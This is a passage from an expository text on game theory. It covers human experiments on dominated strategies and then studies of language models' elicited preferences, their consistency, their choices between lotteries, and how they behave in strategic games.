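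Healy's questions may have affected the choices. When he ran the simultaneous game without the questions, 2 of 30 column players chose L, compared with 19 of 75 in the main experiment.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 97 subjects reported utilities that made defecting best whatever the other player did, but 18 of them cooperated. Like the dominated choices in Brunner and colleagues' experiment, this contradicts a prediction that relies only on how subjects rank outcomes. Healy suggests that these subjects valued cooperating itself as well as the resulting payments. If so, their ranking of payments was not a full ranking of the game's outcomes. The missing part is hard to measure, because paying subjects according to how much they value cooperating would mean sometimes making them cooperate, and their opponents would take that into account.

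Rankings also explain much of the behaviour in Healy's centipede games, in which two players take turns to stop the game or pass. If both care only about their own money, backward induction predicts that the first player stops at once. In one version, passing costs a player $1 if the opponent then stops, but gives the opponent $6 more. In about 44% of the decisions Healy examined, the subject's utilities made passing the better choice whatever the opponent did next. Selfish players therefore had good reason to pass too, and nobody stopped in the first three turns of the final round. In another version, whoever stopped took almost all the money, and few subjects wanted to pass for the other's sake. The first player stopped immediately in 68% of those games, and none went beyond the third turn.

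Healy found no correlation between the irrational choices that people made in different simultaneous games. An analyst who sees someone violate a prediction in one game therefore learns little about whether that person will do so in another.

### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, instead of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, and in both orders because answers can depend on which option comes first.

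They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both variances are 1/2 and the averages differ by 1, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

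As models grew larger, the fit became more accurate and the models gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. This supports the assumption that a model has a ranking. If such rankings are reliable, we need not treat all utility functions alike, as theorems about randomly chosen goals do. Larger models, for instance, tended to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power.

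Averaging over both orders of the options would make a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between every pair, although its choice would be easy to predict from the order. An analyst who wants to predict a single decision has to know how much the order affects the model's choice.

### How stable the rankings are

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores models on how well their choices satisfy various consistency conditions, with 1 as a perfect score. Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models scored 1 on transitivity, the absence of preference cycles, and the lowest-scoring model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.957.

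The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how an agent compares the first two. Repeated deletion relies on this condition, because when we delete B from the running example, we assume that Row still compares T and M as she did before. If a model's choice between T and M depends on whether B is available, we can't predict that choice by solving the smaller game.

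The wording of questions is a further difficulty. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's answers to different forms of question could all come from a single set of dollar values. It finds large inconsistencies, and that the answers depend on the model and on how the question is asked. It doesn't conclude that the answers are useless, since people's stated values also change with the wording. But an analyst who elicits a ranking with one form of question shouldn't assume that the ranking will hold in a game described differently.

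Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained inconsistent choices better than a single utility function. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. It then prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined answers form a cycle, like the majority votes on the park, the library and the pool.

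If Chawla and colleagues are right about a particular model, we can still rule out a strategy that is Börgers-dominated under all three of the model's rankings. If the strategy is dominated under only two of them, the model might play it a third of the time.

A ranking can also change as outcomes draw nearer, so to predict an agent's choice we have to know when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts delayed payments hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of years it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which it values at $750. But when both payments are five years further away, it values them at about $167 and $214, and prefers the larger one.

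### Language models and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utility a model assigns to a lottery matches the average utility of the lottery's prizes, as expected utility theory requires. They asked models to compare lotteries with sure outcomes and fitted a utility to each lottery. The gap between the fitted utility and the average was smaller in more capable models. This held both when the question stated the probabilities and when the model had to estimate them, as with the result of an election.

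The fitted utilities come partly from how often a model changes its answer, so this comparison also tests whether that frequency is related to how the model treats risk. A model could have a clear ranking without the two being related. The shrinking gap suggests that they are related in larger models, but it doesn't show that Mazeika and colleagues measured the utilities precisely enough to settle a close choice, such as whether x is 0.49 or 0.51.

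*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, a study from October 2026, looks at choices between gambles and sure sums of money. Most models tended to choose the option with the higher expected value, but some were much less reliable at this than others.

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took the gamble when its expected value was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
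| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-4o mini took 53.6% of the gambles with the lower expected value. When the two options had the same expected value, most models usually took the sure sum. Expected-utility theory allows this kind of risk aversion.

Prospect theory fitted the choices best for eight of the nine models, which suggests that an analyst shouldn't treat the models' choices between lotteries as exact evidence about a utility function. But strict dominance by a pure strategy still holds under prospect theory, as Metzger and Rieger showed. People usually dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, but the models showed this tendency only weakly and inconsistently.

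*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses the Allais paradox to point out that a failed test doesn't identify which part of expected-utility theory is wrong. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $5 million has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be above 10/11 and the second requires it to be below 10/11.

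The usual explanation is that these people violate the independence axiom. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that they may instead be undecided. If an agent's set of utility functions includes values on both sides of 10/11, it has no preference in either decision and may choose either option.

Under both explanations, an analyst who treats the choices as inequalities will get a contradiction. But repeated Börgers deletion can still work for players who violate independence, as Epstein showed, and for undecided players.

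### From stated preferences to behaviour

Consistent answers help predict a model's behaviour only if the model acts on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

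The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised that if the work won, it would fund an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
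| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, though the second shows that the models could do better work when asked. An expected-utility maximiser might also do equally well for both outcomes if effort doesn't lower its utility and it prefers both outcomes to no change. That could explain the results for saving lives, but it is less convincing for policies, since a model may rank some of them below no change. The models did do worse work for harmful outcomes, but Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because models had probably been trained to reject them, without using the models' own rankings.

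We shouldn't use a ranking from a questionnaire to predict how hard a model will work for an outcome, though it may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study from 2026 in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

### Language models in games

Researchers can avoid elicitation by giving a model a goal, such as winning a game. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of 50 strategic games, researchers solved 27 games and had models play against the equilibrium strategy. They counted how often a model's action had zero regret, meaning no other action would have done better on average against that strategy. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, chose such an action 99% of the time. On the hardest games, most other frontier models did so between 87% and 95% of the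 time.

This means that at most about 1% of Astra's actions could have been strictly dominated, because a strictly dominated action is worse than some alternative against any opponent and so can't have zero regret. The true share may be much lower, since an action can be a poor reply to the equilibrium but a good reply to another strategy. The result supports the first round of deletion for a capable model that has adopted the game's scoring as its goal. It is weaker evidence about belief in rationality, because a model can find a good move without thinking about what its opponent believes.

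*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) directly tests how Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B reason about opponents. It uses level-k theory, in which a level-0 player doesn't reason strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In one condition, the researchers describe the opponent's depth of reasoning to the model, and in the other, the model has to infer it from only the opponent's past actions.

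Comparing the two conditions can separate a model's ability to follow a chain of reasoning from its ability to recognise how an opponent thinks. Repeated deletion assumes that an agent expects its opponent to be rational, but neither condition shows whether a model would expect this of an unfamiliar opponent.

One of the games is the 11–20 game. In its standard form, each player asks for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of $20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20. Every number is therefore rationalizable, so no choice a model makes can contradict common belief in rationality. A ring game with a dominant strategy at the end, like Kneeland's, gives a sharper test because repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves one choice for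 each player.

A model that reasons perfectly may still need to allow for weaker reasoning in others. In a beauty contest, players guess a number, and the winner is whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds. If it is common knowledge that all players are rational, they guess zero, which is the equilibrium, but people often guess higher. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that larger models reason more deeply and eventually move away from human play towards the equilibrium. But if a large group of people guess 30 on average and the fraction is two-thirds, a model that guesses zero will lose to one that guesses 20.

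None of these experiments includes both parts of Brunner and colleagues' design, in which subjects rank the outcomes of a game and then play it. Such a test would show whether a language model avoids strategies that are strictly dominated according to its own ranking. Researchers would have to repeat the test with different wordings and option orders, because otherwise they couldn't tell a dominated choice from a change in the ranking.
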